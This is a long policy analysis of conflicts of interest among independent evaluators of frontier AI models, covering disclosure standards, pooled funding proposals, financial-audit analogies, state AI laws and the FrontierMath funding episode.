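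Developers are also partly responsible for the shortage, since they decide who gets access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites earlier research showing that researchers who probe models may lose that access or face legal threats. Evaluators gain experience by testing frontier models, so the developers' choices about access also determine who will be experienced in future. METR's employee had to learn how Anthropic's infrastructure worked, and an outsider with the same three weeks and the same access could presumably have learned some of it too. A rule that keeps the present evaluators because they are the only experienced ones could easily prevent others from gaining experience. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, since they want evaluators' capacity to grow along with the work and suggest using several organisations where necessary.

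The argument shows why nobody should exclude everyone who has ever had a connection to a frontier developer. It gives much less reason to keep an evaluator that still holds a developer's shares, or one that earned a third of last year's income from the company it is assessing. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators should, at a minimum, avoid "significant commercial ties" to the developers they assess. A third of a year's income is surely significant, so the evaluator in the invented case would probably fail their test, however fully it disclosed the income.

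### What evaluators disclose and what they refuse

The AEF-1 standard turns this position into practices that evaluators adopt themselves. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, explains how it complies under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and sensitive information.

SecureBio discloses in every public report whether it received funding for the work and any other potential conflict of interest relevant to the assessment. It refuses pay that depends on results and lets no AI developer control its research, either organisationally or financially. It also chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports.

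Developers may mark confidential business information for redaction, and SecureBio also removes biological details that could help someone do harm. Whenever it removes something, it tells readers whether the removal materially affects the conclusions.

The headings on access and methods also matter for independence, because a developer can bias a result without paying anyone. SecureBio asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, which show what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. It reports which versions it received and for how long, and says so if the access was inadequate.

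SecureBio also has practices that make a close relationship with developers less risky, regardless of how readers react to the disclosure. It keeps some test tasks entirely private and compares a model's performance on them with its performance on tasks that SecureBio has shared with others. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them in training. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores, so that they cannot tune a model to particular tasks, and forbids them to train on any part of its tests.

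When METR assesses companies, it commits to mitigating conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing in its reports any that remain. It thus treats disclosure as the remedy for conflicts it could not remove. METR has refused the companies' money and relies on donations from foundations and individuals, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office.

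METR still receives free use of models. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have given it access and tokens, and says it uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The companies therefore support more of METR's work than the assessments of their own models. METR's public account does not give the tokens' monetary value, so readers cannot compare it with the fee another evaluator might have charged.

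Medical journals have long used standard forms for declaring conflicts of interest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers who run trials of AI products use the forms of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. The researchers would report in-kind support, explicitly including access to a company's models, and flag any support from the company whose product they are testing. Investigators and members of a trial's committees would also disclose non-financial conflicts.

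For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest measures that go beyond disclosure. Evaluators could rotate between successive reviews, which would limit the friendships that make people reluctant to criticise. They could also face a cooling-off period before joining a developer they had assessed, or one of its competitors. This would protect the developer's secrets and, Charnock and colleagues argue, give evaluators less reason to please a company they could not soon join. Both measures strain the limited supply of experts. Each new team has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, and good candidates may turn down work that restricts their next job. If there are too few people to rotate, Charnock and colleagues suggest that colleagues of the evaluators who do not work inside the developeroperiodically review the findings instead.

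Of these schemes, only the audit card relies wholly on disclosure. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Audit Cards* as a checklist for reporting the context of an evaluation, which an evaluator can publish separately or include in an existing report. The section on integrity covers how the auditors were chosen, by what criteria, and whether an independent third party helped choose them. It also covers their relationships with the organisation under evaluation, including past payments and financial interests, and any steps taken to mitigate these conflicts. The questions on contracts cover the form of payment, non-disclosure agreements and any reward for finding flaws. An evaluator whose fee depended on a good result could comply simply by completing the card truthfully.

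| Scheme | Disclosed | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Funding or its absence, other relevant conflicts, access received, whether redactions affect the conclusions | Pay that depends on results, control by a developer, redactions that hide bad findings |
| METR's policies | Conflicts that METR could not mitigate | Donations from frontier companies' employees; METR has also taken no money from AI companies |
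| Charnock and colleagues' proposals | Financial, professional and personal conflicts, whether redactions affect the conclusions | Significant commercial ties, pay or other rewards that depend on results |
| Staufer and colleagues' audit card | Selection, past payments, financial interests, contract terms | Nothing |

So most holders of this position think some conflicts need more than disclosure. The clearest example is pay that depends on results. A hospital that learned the evaluator's fee would double if the model passed could do little with the report except disregard it, so the evaluator might as well refuse such a fee. Evaluators' bans on such conflicts resemble the non-waivable conflicts in the arbitrators' guidelines, but evaluators mostly impose the bans on themselves and could drop them. SecureBio promises to keep a dated log of changes to its practices, which would at least let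 readers notice if it dropped a ban.

Whether an evaluator bans a tie or discloses it also depends on whether it can do without that tie. METR can refuse fees because donors support it, while SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs. Neither can test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, so both accept that tie and disclose it. This approach is practical, but it means that the fact that a tie is permitted shows only that evaluators find it hard to avoid. The hope of continued access is one of the permitted ties, and METR has described how it influenced the design of its own work.

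### How often reports mentioned conflicts

Disclosure can help only if evaluators and developers do it. To check whether they do, Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, written by developers and outside bodies between 2023 and February 2025. They drew up nine components of good reporting from a review of 25 papers, then scored each report by hand, giving 2 for a comprehensive account of a component, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. The scores measured openness, not the quality of the evaluation. A report with no outside review could earn full marks for that component if the omission was disclosed and justified.

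Integrity, which covers selection, conflicts and contracts, came last of the nine, averaging 0.15 out of 2. Reports did much better at describing what they had tested, averaging 1.25. Only three reports earned any points for integrity, with one point each: Cohere's paper on its Aya model and two Google papers on Gemini. Even these tended to describe the contracts of people who had supplied human scores for comparison, and said less about the auditors.

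Seven of the 20 reports came from outside bodies (Apollo Research, METR and government AI safety institutes), and all seven scored zero for integrity. So did all five of the developers' system or model cards in the sample, which were for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. A hospital that relied on any of those cards would have learned nothing about how the developer chose an outside evaluator or what it gave the evaluator in return.

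An evaluator that scored zero was not necessarily hiding a conflict. A government institute with no commercial interest in a model might not have thought to say so. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that their scale is coarse and their sample incomplete, and the reports cover an earlier generation of models. But an evaluator would have earned credit for stating that it had no conflicts, and none of the seven outside reports earned even the one point given for a minimal statement about selection, conflicts or contracts.

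Interviews with people in the field suggest ordinary reasons why details about evaluators are missing. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts and used eight of the interviews. One expert, who develops evaluations at an AI company, attributed the omissions to lack of time or to a belief that the technical description was enough to prove quality. Others said that people mostly judge an evaluator informally, by its past work and reputation. That may work for specialists who know everyone involved, but it helps little for outsiders such as hospitals.

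The rules of the time did not require much more either. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 governance frameworks, a mix of laws, voluntary norms and company policies, and found that only 8 called for information about the integrity of the process. They counted the European Union's rules among the eight, but noted that the third draft of the EU's code of practice appeared to require checks for conflicts when developers used external auditors without requiring developers to report them in the document they submit about their model.

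A reader of a system card would want to know at least whether the developer paid each outside evaluator, whether it gave the evaluator free use of its models, what the two had worked on together before, and who could edit the findings. METR has answered all four questions publicly, but in different places. Its description of itself covers payment, free model use and past partnerships, while its report on GPT-5.6 Sol covers OpenAI's editing rights. SecureBio promises to state its funding in its own public reports, and its published principles explain the editing rules.

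These commitments bind the evaluators, but the developer controls the system card and can summarise SecureBio's findings there without repeating the disclosure that accompanied them. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. But people who read only the card still see only what the developer chose to include, which is a good reason to put the four answers in the card itself.

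### Whether a common format would expose the gaps

People can leave things out of voluntary disclosures, and the Audit Cards scores suggest that they do. Defenders reply that a common format would make the omissions visible, and Staufer and colleagues offer their checklist for this purpose. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a related standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for what developers should report about tests of their models' dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. *STREAM*, which staff of METR and SecureBio helped write, covers what the tests measured, how evaluators ran them and how the results informed decisions.

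A standard format helps because readers can't tell why a free-form report doesn't mention payments. Suppose the hospital compares the invented evaluator's report, which discloses the income on its first page, with a report on a rival model that does not mention money. The second evaluator may have received nothing, or it may have received more and not disclosed it. If both had completed an audit card, each would have had to say whether the developer had paid it before. Readers could ask about a blank, and somebody could later expose a false "no" as a lie. The format also protects the honest evaluator, which otherwise looks worse than a rival that disclosed nothing.

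There is some evidence that disclosure can work. NPR could report how little time SecureBio had to test OpenAI's Astra because SecureBio had filled in an AEF-1 disclosure, and the standard provided a benchmark for judging that time. But conflicts of interest are harder to judge than testing time, because readers can compare four days with a benchmark of 20, while no standard sets a limit on free tokens.

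The format also needs readers who notice blanks and can act on them. Two of the experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports at a high level because they lack time and technical understanding. Staufer and colleagues also concede that outsiders may struggle to verify what a card says, and that small evaluators may not have the capacity to complete one. Making the cards compulsory would deal with refusals to complete them, but somebody would still have to check the answers. Experiments on how readers and advisers respond to disclosure, discussed later in this report, give further reason for caution about how readers use a complete card.

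A standard that only the evaluator completes has another gap, because the developer alone knows some important facts. Staufer and colleagues want audit cards to address "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to give it the answer it wants. But an evaluator may not know which other evaluators the developer considered or why it rejected them. If a developer had approached three evaluators and chosen the most lenient, that evaluator could answer every question about itself fully and truthfully, and the hospital would see no blanks.

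## The case for taking selection, payment and publication out of the developer's hands

A developer that hired the most lenient of three evaluators can hire it again next year, whatever that evaluator discloses. To prevent this, people who favour structural independence would take selection, payment, access or publication out of the assessed developer's control, because disclosing an incentive does not remove it. In the hypothetical hospital example, the evaluator still depends on the developer for a third of its income after telling the hospital so.

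*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that banning pay that depends on results is not enough while auditors still hope for future work or access. It therefore recommends urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026, before the industry grows much larger. It also calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and public registers of conflicts, so it treats disclosure as one safeguard among several.

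Kalkar and colleagues draw their warning from credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they sold. A bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another, and investors relied on the grades when deciding what to buy. Securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings and then collapsed with the housing market. The sellers' payments were publicly known, so the episode suggests that knowing about a conflict does not protect the people who rely on the result. But the conflict may not fully explain the bad ratings, because the agencies also misjudged how many mortgages could fail at once, which they might have done whoever paid them.

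### Letting a third body choose and pay

In 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that the leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They cite spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, which would make the contribution roughly $10 million to $50 million, and they compare this to the average audit fee of a large listed American company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and decide who qualifies as an assessor. The developers' Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial funding.

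This plan could start without a new law, but a developer that disliked its results could stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust that holds the board members' contracts, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law requiring companies to pay in advance.

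The scheme would divide the work between two bodies. One would decide which organisations are qualified to evaluate each kind of system. The other, a fund administrator, would collect the fees, assign the evaluators and pay them. Developers and evaluators would have no role in governing the administrator.

An evaluator would bid for a job by submitting a plan that states the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needs. A committee would first check each bid for technical quality, expertise and security, and compare prices only among the bids that passed. If several evaluators qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The developer could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but it could not pick the evaluator most likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

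The administrator would pay when the evaluator reached agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection or delivering the final assessment. It would not need to see the findings, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest that seeing them might threaten its impartiality. An evaluator could not earn extra for a favourable result. Nor could it earn extra for discovering more failures, because a bounty for failures would give evaluators a reason to exaggerate them.

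Suppose five honest evaluators would get 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 of 100 attacks through the model's defences. A developer that knows their habits picks the one who would get 2 through, and the hospital reads that 2 attacks succeeded. If the committee picked the evaluator at random, with equal chances, the expected result would be 5. The hospital would still get the mildest report one time in five, but the developer could no longer guarantee it.

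Disclosure remains useful under this scheme because evaluators would tell the committee about their ties before the work began, when the committee could still choose someone else. The hospital now learns about the same ties from a finished report, when it can only decide how much of the report to believe.

There are precedents for making an industry pay for scrutiny without letting it choose who does the work. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trial results. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US government and vehicle manufacturers, but separate committees independent of these sponsors oversee and review its research. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a British arrangement in which the financial regulator can order an expert review of a firm at the firm's expense.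 Either the regulator or the firm appoints the expert, so this arrangement does not always take selection away from the firm.

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists other possible payers, including insurers and business customers in high-stakes sectors. Insurers look promising because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But they bear only the losses they cover, so they might care little about harms their policies exclude. The paper says that evidence on these payment arrangements is limited and recommends none of them yet.

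### Access still has to come from somewhere

Even when a fund selects and pays an evaluator, the evaluator cannot test an unreleased model until the developer gives it access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* separates authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. It counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but a provider's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. METR's free tokens would presumably be classed with the credits.

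The paper applied this distinction to twelve African evaluation projects and to the joint tests run by the international network of AI safety institutes. Evaluators who had authority over design but not over infrastructure were never more than partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because the paper counts being able to keep an evaluation programme going as part of independence. But the result still points to a real gap in any reform that changes only who pays, since it can leave evaluators without authority over infrastructure.

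Kalkar and colleagues would close the gap with an arbitration authority. A developer that refused a request for information would have to propose an alternative, and the authority would decide whether it was good enough. An evaluator that still lacked evidence could report that it could not reach a conclusion, so a developer could not obtain a pass by withholding material. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and says auditors should draw adverse inferences from unjustified refusals, as financial auditors do. Such inferences could overstate the risk at a company that is merely secretive, as happened with AI Lab Watch's score for Google.

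### Limits on evaluators' own ties

Other proposals leave the developer's role unchanged and restrict what evaluators may own, earn or do. One would limit how much of an evaluator's income can come from a single client. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. The evaluator in the invented case, which gets a third of its fees from one client, would exceed either limit.

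These limits are hard to meet because there are few frontier developers. An evaluator that worked only for them would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15%, and at least ten to stay within 10%. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators may have to find other kinds of work. A pooled fund avoids the problem because an evaluator that assessed the same developer several times would depend on the fund, rather than the developer, for its next job.

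Proposals on shareholdings differ in strictness. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or an immediate family member directly hold shares. *Frontier AI Auditing* would apply the ban to lead auditors and let others on the team hold shares if they disclosed them, because many experts hold shares in frontier companies and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell quickly. Index funds need separate treatment, since someone can own a small part of a developer through a pension without choosing to.

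Evaluators that also sell advice or other services to a developer have a different conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Such a ban would also keep evaluators from judging safeguards they had recommended.

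*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes cooling-off periods in both directions, so a developer's former employees would also have to wait before auditing it. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question. The subcontractor might then do the actual work while the lead auditor led in name only. The paper suggests making lead auditors sign their findings, which would at least make a named person answerable for them.

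Koivula and Tlaie would also make assessors rotate after a set period with one company, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. Rotation makes most sense when someone other than the developer assigns the work. It works badly if the developer picks the replacement, because each change gives the developer another chance to look for a lenient assessor.

### Publishing without the developer's permission

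A developer that cannot choose its evaluator may still be able to block publication of the report. Kalkar and colleagues would bar companies from suppressing or altering findings, or from making payment depend on them. The company could reply to the findings and document any corrections. If it disputed a technical finding, a panel that had no part in the original evaluation would review it, and the assessment record would show any remaining disagreement.

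Under this scheme, publication would not require the company's consent, but the public would get only a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. The company and the body that oversees evaluators would get the complete report. A hospital that read only the public statement might learn that the model had passed without learning that 2 of 100 attacks succeeded. If the evaluation covered the hospital's use of the model, the hospital would also receive the findings relevant to that use.

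*Frontier AI Auditing* gives the company more control by letting it publish its own summary if the auditor attests that the summary is fair. Arbitration would settle disputes about redactions. Charnock and colleagues prefer that evaluators write the public report and keep editorial control, with the developer having only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. This protects the hospital better because a summary can be fair overall and still omit a detail that a particular reader needs. But developers would have to let outsiders describe their internal systems in public, which may make them more cautious about what they let evaluators see.

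### How financial auditing prohibits ties

Listed companies in the United States must have their accounts audited, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, decides when an auditor counts as independent. Its rule, 17 C.F.R. 210.2-01, requires independence "both in fact and in appearance". *Qualifications of accountants* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, explains that the rule therefore restricts financial, employment and business relationships between auditor and client, and certain non-audit services.

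For cases that the specific restrictions do not settle, the SEC applies a general standard. It considers four questions, which TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) sets out:

- Does the relationship or service create a mutual or conflicting interest between auditor and client?
- Does it put auditors in the position of auditing their own work?
- Does it make the auditor act as the client's management or employee?
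- Does it make the auditor an advocate for the client?

The standard also depends on what a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude about the auditor's impartiality. Disclosure cannot help an auditor who fails this test, because the test already assumes that the investor knows those facts. An auditor with a prohibited shareholding has to give up either the shares or the audit, even after telling investors about the shares.

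The rule is meant to protect public confidence as well as accuracy. When the SEC amended it in 2020, the agency quoted the Supreme Court's 1984 statement that accurate accounts are not enough and "the public must also perceive them as being accurate". The rule therefore protects investors who took no part in choosing the auditor, and neither the company nor its auditor can waive that protection by agreeing to a tie between them.

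After Enron collapsed, Congress strengthened these restrictions in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. As Kalkar and colleagues explain, the act bars auditors from selling audit clients certain other services, which might be worth more than the audit or make it less impartial. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies, and moved responsibility for hiring the auditor to a committee of the company's board.

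The company still pays its auditor, however. Kalkar and colleagues cite the oversight board as a model for a pooled fund because companies must pay fees to support it. But those fees pay for supervising auditors, not for the audits, and the board does not assign auditors to companies. A fund that chose and paid AI evaluators would go considerably further than American financial auditing. Matching financial auditing would mean strictly limiting evaluators' ties to developers while still letting developers choose and pay them.

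### What AI laws require

Recent AI rules partly follow the financial model. None of the European, Illinois and California provisions below appears to rely on disclosure alone, but some are more specific than others.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary to sign. Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Because evaluators must be independent, one that isn't could not make up for it by disclosing its ties. However, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the duty depends on signatories' being able to find qualified assessors. Signatories must also find these assessors themselves, so developers keep their role in selection.

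Illinois's SB 315 has a more specific financial test. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, except that the developer may pay for the audit if the payment doesn't depend on the results. An auditor with shares in the developer would fail however openly it disclosed them. The invented evaluator might pass if all its income was payment for audits, because the test restricts the kind of financial tie, not how much the auditor depends on the fee.

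The Illinois law applies to frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audits check whether developers follow their own published safety frameworks. A fully independent auditor could therefore find that a developer had complied, even if its framework was weak. Illinois still went further than New York, which removed a similar audit requirement from its AI law after months of negotiation in which the industry had a strong influence.

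California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets criteria for organisations that want the state to designate them as independent verifiers. A state agency must consider whether an applicant identifies and manages its conflicts and ensures that financial relationships do not affect its judgement. The applicant should have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses and should reach its conclusions free from that company's control. It may accept payment from the company at "reasonable market rates", but not on terms that depend on the results.

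Disclosure alone would not meet these criteria, because applicants must manage conflicts as well as identify them. But the act's express ban covers operational and managerial dependence and omits financial dependence. The agency could add an income limit when it writes the detailed criteria, which are due by January 2028. BSA, a software industry group, complained in August 2026 that the bill contained few objective minimum qualifications and left substantial questions open. As a continuing check, the act requires designated organisations to disclose each year any changes to their funding that bear on their independence. The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an organisation must also take account of conflicts that impair its independence.

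A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, who have until 2029 to register. According to CIO Dive, the law includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Because independence and transparency are separate standards, an auditor that disclosed a tie would presumably still have to show that it was independent.

Neither SB 315 nor SB 813 has a separate body assign the evaluator, so a developer could comply with either law and still choose the most lenient evaluator that passes the independence test.

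### Whether strict rules would leave enough experts

The shortage of experts is the most practical objection to strict rules. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which supports tighter rules, estimates that specialised organisations probably employ only a few hundred full-time staff on frontier AI safety evaluation. Long cooling-off periods and bans on shareholdings would exclude some of them.

The objection is much weaker against changing who selects and pays the evaluators. A pooled fund need not exclude anyone, since the same people could assess the same models for a different client. It would work poorly only where a single organisation has the necessary skill, because the developer then has no choice of evaluator to give up.

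Supporters of strict rules also want to enlarge the pool of evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training academic researchers, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of the fund for training and new entrants. They would also test evaluators' skill, sometimes by inserting simulated cases into ordinary work without telling the evaluator. If newcomers find as many planted flaws as experts with ties to the developer, there is much less reason to accept those ties. Finding far fewer would show that the shortage is real and make the exception easier to defend. These tests would take time to build, and Illinois's first audits are due in 2028.

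### Whether assigned evaluators would have their own leanings

Another objection is that whoever takes control of evaluations from the developer could also bias them. A government might use assigned evaluations to punish a company it disliked or protect one it favoured. A fund whose staff all feared the same catastrophe might keep choosing evaluators who shared that fear. Kalkar and colleagues call for more research on political and ideological conflicts, which they admit are harder to identify and contain than financial ones.

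Their first reply is that developer selection does not avoid the problem. They cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between current evaluators and frontier company staff and warn of an intellectual monoculture. A developer can also choose an evaluator because its views are convenient. The reply is fair, but a central fund could make the problem worse in one respect. Evaluators chosen by separate developers may at least have different biases, whereas a biased administrator could skew every evaluation the same way.

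The proposals therefore divide power among several bodies. Lawmakers would decide which systems need evaluation, so that evaluators could not promote their own priorities by choosing what to regulate. The committee members who assign the work would serve fixed terms and stand aside when they had a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that its proposed oversight body for auditors have varied sources of funding and a board with strong representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and that several governments help appoint and remove members. These arrangements would require extensive new institutions, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies they describe do not exist yet.

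A more direct safeguard is to pay for a second evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside money for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies that paid into the fund nor the original evaluator could block a repeat. If someone suspected that the first evaluator was biased for or against the developer, the fund could pay another with different views to run the tests again. The hospital could then compare two sets of results, which it normally can't do, although two evaluators trained in the same small field might still miss the same attacks.

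## Whom a developer's acceptance of an evaluator binds

Accepting a disclosed conflict usually settles the matter in arbitration, where the parties who accept the arbitrator are also bound by the award. Westchester, for example, kept quiet about the appraiser's supposed fee and remained bound by the award. When a developer accepts an evaluator, much of the risk of a bad report falls on people who never agreed to the evaluator, so funds, committees and repeat evaluations may still be needed.

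A developer may also have more control over an evaluation than a party has over an arbitration. If an arbitration were run like many of the early "external" audits that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes, one side could appoint the whole panel and suppress an award it disliked.

The waiver cases described earlier concern judges, arbitrators and an appraiser. None of them applies waiver to an AI evaluation, so extending the rule to one is an argument by analogy, which a court or regulator may or may not accept.

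The test is knowledge, a voluntary choice to go ahead and a full opportunity to object. The Third Circuit found all three in *Arco Enterprises, Inc. v. Operative Plasterers' & Cement Masons' International Ass'n* (2005).

Suppose the hospital in the invented case has now read the disclosure and signed a contract for the model, after a regulator approved the evaluator. The member of the public is a patient whose records the model will handle.

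| Objector | Knew of the tie? | Had a choice? | Could object in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes, it picked the evaluator | Yes, before hiring |
| Hospital | Yes, as far as the report disclosed it | Over the model, but not over the evaluator | No, the evaluation was finished |
| Regulator | Yes, if the evaluator disclosed it when applying | Yes, it could refuse approval | Yes, before approval and perhaps later |
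| Patient | No | No | No |

### A developer that dislikes the result

The rule fits the developer well. Suppose 40 of the 100 attacks had succeeded, and the developer called the evaluator biased. It could hardly blame the income, which gave the evaluator a reason to be lenient. It might say instead that the evaluator's staff have long argued that AI companies release models too soon. But if they had published those views beforehand, the developer knew about them when it hired the evaluator.

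Arbitration law has a rule for almost the same situation. The 1985 model arbitration law of UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, lets a party challenge an arbitrator it appointed "only for reasons of which he becomes aware after the appointment". ICSID's *Challenge of Arbitrators* describes the same limit in UNCITRAL's arbitration rules. By analogy, the developer could still complain if it learned later that the lead tester secretly owned shares in a competitor. It could also argue that the attacks were unrealistic or that the evaluator had miscounted, because those objections concern the work rather than the choice of evaluator.

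A developer can state its objection to an auditor when it hires one, even if it has no real choice about whom to hire. That would be the case if the law required an audit, as Illinois's will, and only one qualified auditor were available. A developer could also object to an evaluator assigned to it under a pooled fund that allowed objections. In either case, a developer that said nothing then and complained after a bad result would be in much the same position as Westchester.

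Developers also use evaluators' reputations when the results are good. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that independent, trusted third-party evaluations play "a critical role in strengthening the safety ecosystem". If a developer quotes an evaluator's favourable findings in one system card and calls the same evaluator biased after the next test, it is saving its objection until it gets a bad result, which the waiver rule exists to prevent.

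This argument helps the public only when the report is unfavourable. If the report records 2 successful attacks out of 100, the developer doesn't want to object, so preventing it from objecting protects nobody. When the evaluator depends on the developer for income, the greater worry is a report that is too favourable, and the hospital, the regulator and the patient have reason to complain about that.

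### People who did not choose the evaluator

The hospital knew about the evaluator's income from the developer when it signed. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence, so a hospital reading a report that follows the standard should at least learn of that dependence. The hospital could then hardly claim that the tie was hidden. But it might not know whether the developer had first rejected two stricter evaluators, and in *Tenaska* the waiver failed because the arbitrator had left out the facts that mattered.

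The hospital also had nobody to object to. The duty to object before a hearing makes sense only if the hearing is still to come and someone can replace the arbitrator. The hospital first learned of the income from a finished report. It could refuse to buy the model, but it could not have the evaluator replaced.

A large hospital chain might have enough bargaining power to demand a second evaluation before signing. If the developer offered one and the chain turned it down to save time, the chain would look much more like a party that had waived its objection to the evaluator's tie to the developer. Even then, it would have waived only that objection, and could still complain if the result turned out to be false.

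The regulator comes closer to meeting the test. Under California's SB 813, for instance, the state agency considers an organisation's conflicts both before and after designating it. An agency that approved the evaluator after learning about the income would have made an informed choice and had more than one chance to object.

There are still good reasons not to bind the regulator to its approval. It approves an organisation, while the conflict may arise from a later contract. An evaluator that earned 5% of its income from the developer when it applied may earn a third two years later. The regulator also acts for people who did not take part in the approval. Its approval should not waive the public's interest in honest evaluations, just as litigants cannot waive the public's interest in honest courts. It would be unfair, though, to punish an evaluator later for a tie it had fully disclosed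 before the agency approved it. The agency could instead require the evaluator to reduce the tie before its next evaluation.

The patient meets none of the conditions. She did not know about the evaluation, and neither the developer nor the hospital asked her about it. An old treatise on contracts supports the idea that one party's tolerance does not bind another. According to Page, in *Sec 2535 Qualifications Of Arbitrators*, if one side lets the other appoint its own agent as an arbitrator, the other side may still object to a biased arbitrator the first side appoints. If accepting a conflict does not bind even the opposing party in the same arbitration, it is hard to see how the developer's or the hospital's acceptance could bind a patient outside the arrangement.

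### Late disclosure at FrontierMath

People can also commit themselves before they learn of a tie, as the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath did. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, announced this benchmark in November 2024. Its problems were difficult and unpublished, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that the model had solved just over 25% of the problems. Epoch had put the scores of models such as GPT-4 below 2%, according to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

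The first four versions of Epoch's paper did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. A fifth version, dated the day of the o3 announcement, thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". In January 2025 a contractor on the project objected in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements, and their instructions forbade them even to email about the problems. The contractor believed most of them expected the questions and answers to stay private to Epoch.

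Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding or OpenAI's access to much of the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not which one. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because it might be impossible to check.

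Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it had requested before the November announcement and received shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

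Epoch added that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. This is hard to reconcile with Besiroglu's statement that the contract prevented disclosure of the funding source, unless the contract let Epoch say that the sponsor was an AI company but not name OpenAI. That would explain why contributors did not know the company's name, but not why many of them did not know that the sponsor was an AI company.

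FrontierMath differs from an ordinary commissioned evaluation because OpenAI commissioned the problems and then tested o3 itself. The main worry was that OpenAI could use its access to the problems to improve its score. Commenters on the post pointed out that, even without training on the problems, OpenAI could test many experimental models on them and keep whatever worked. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test on problems OpenAI had not seen.

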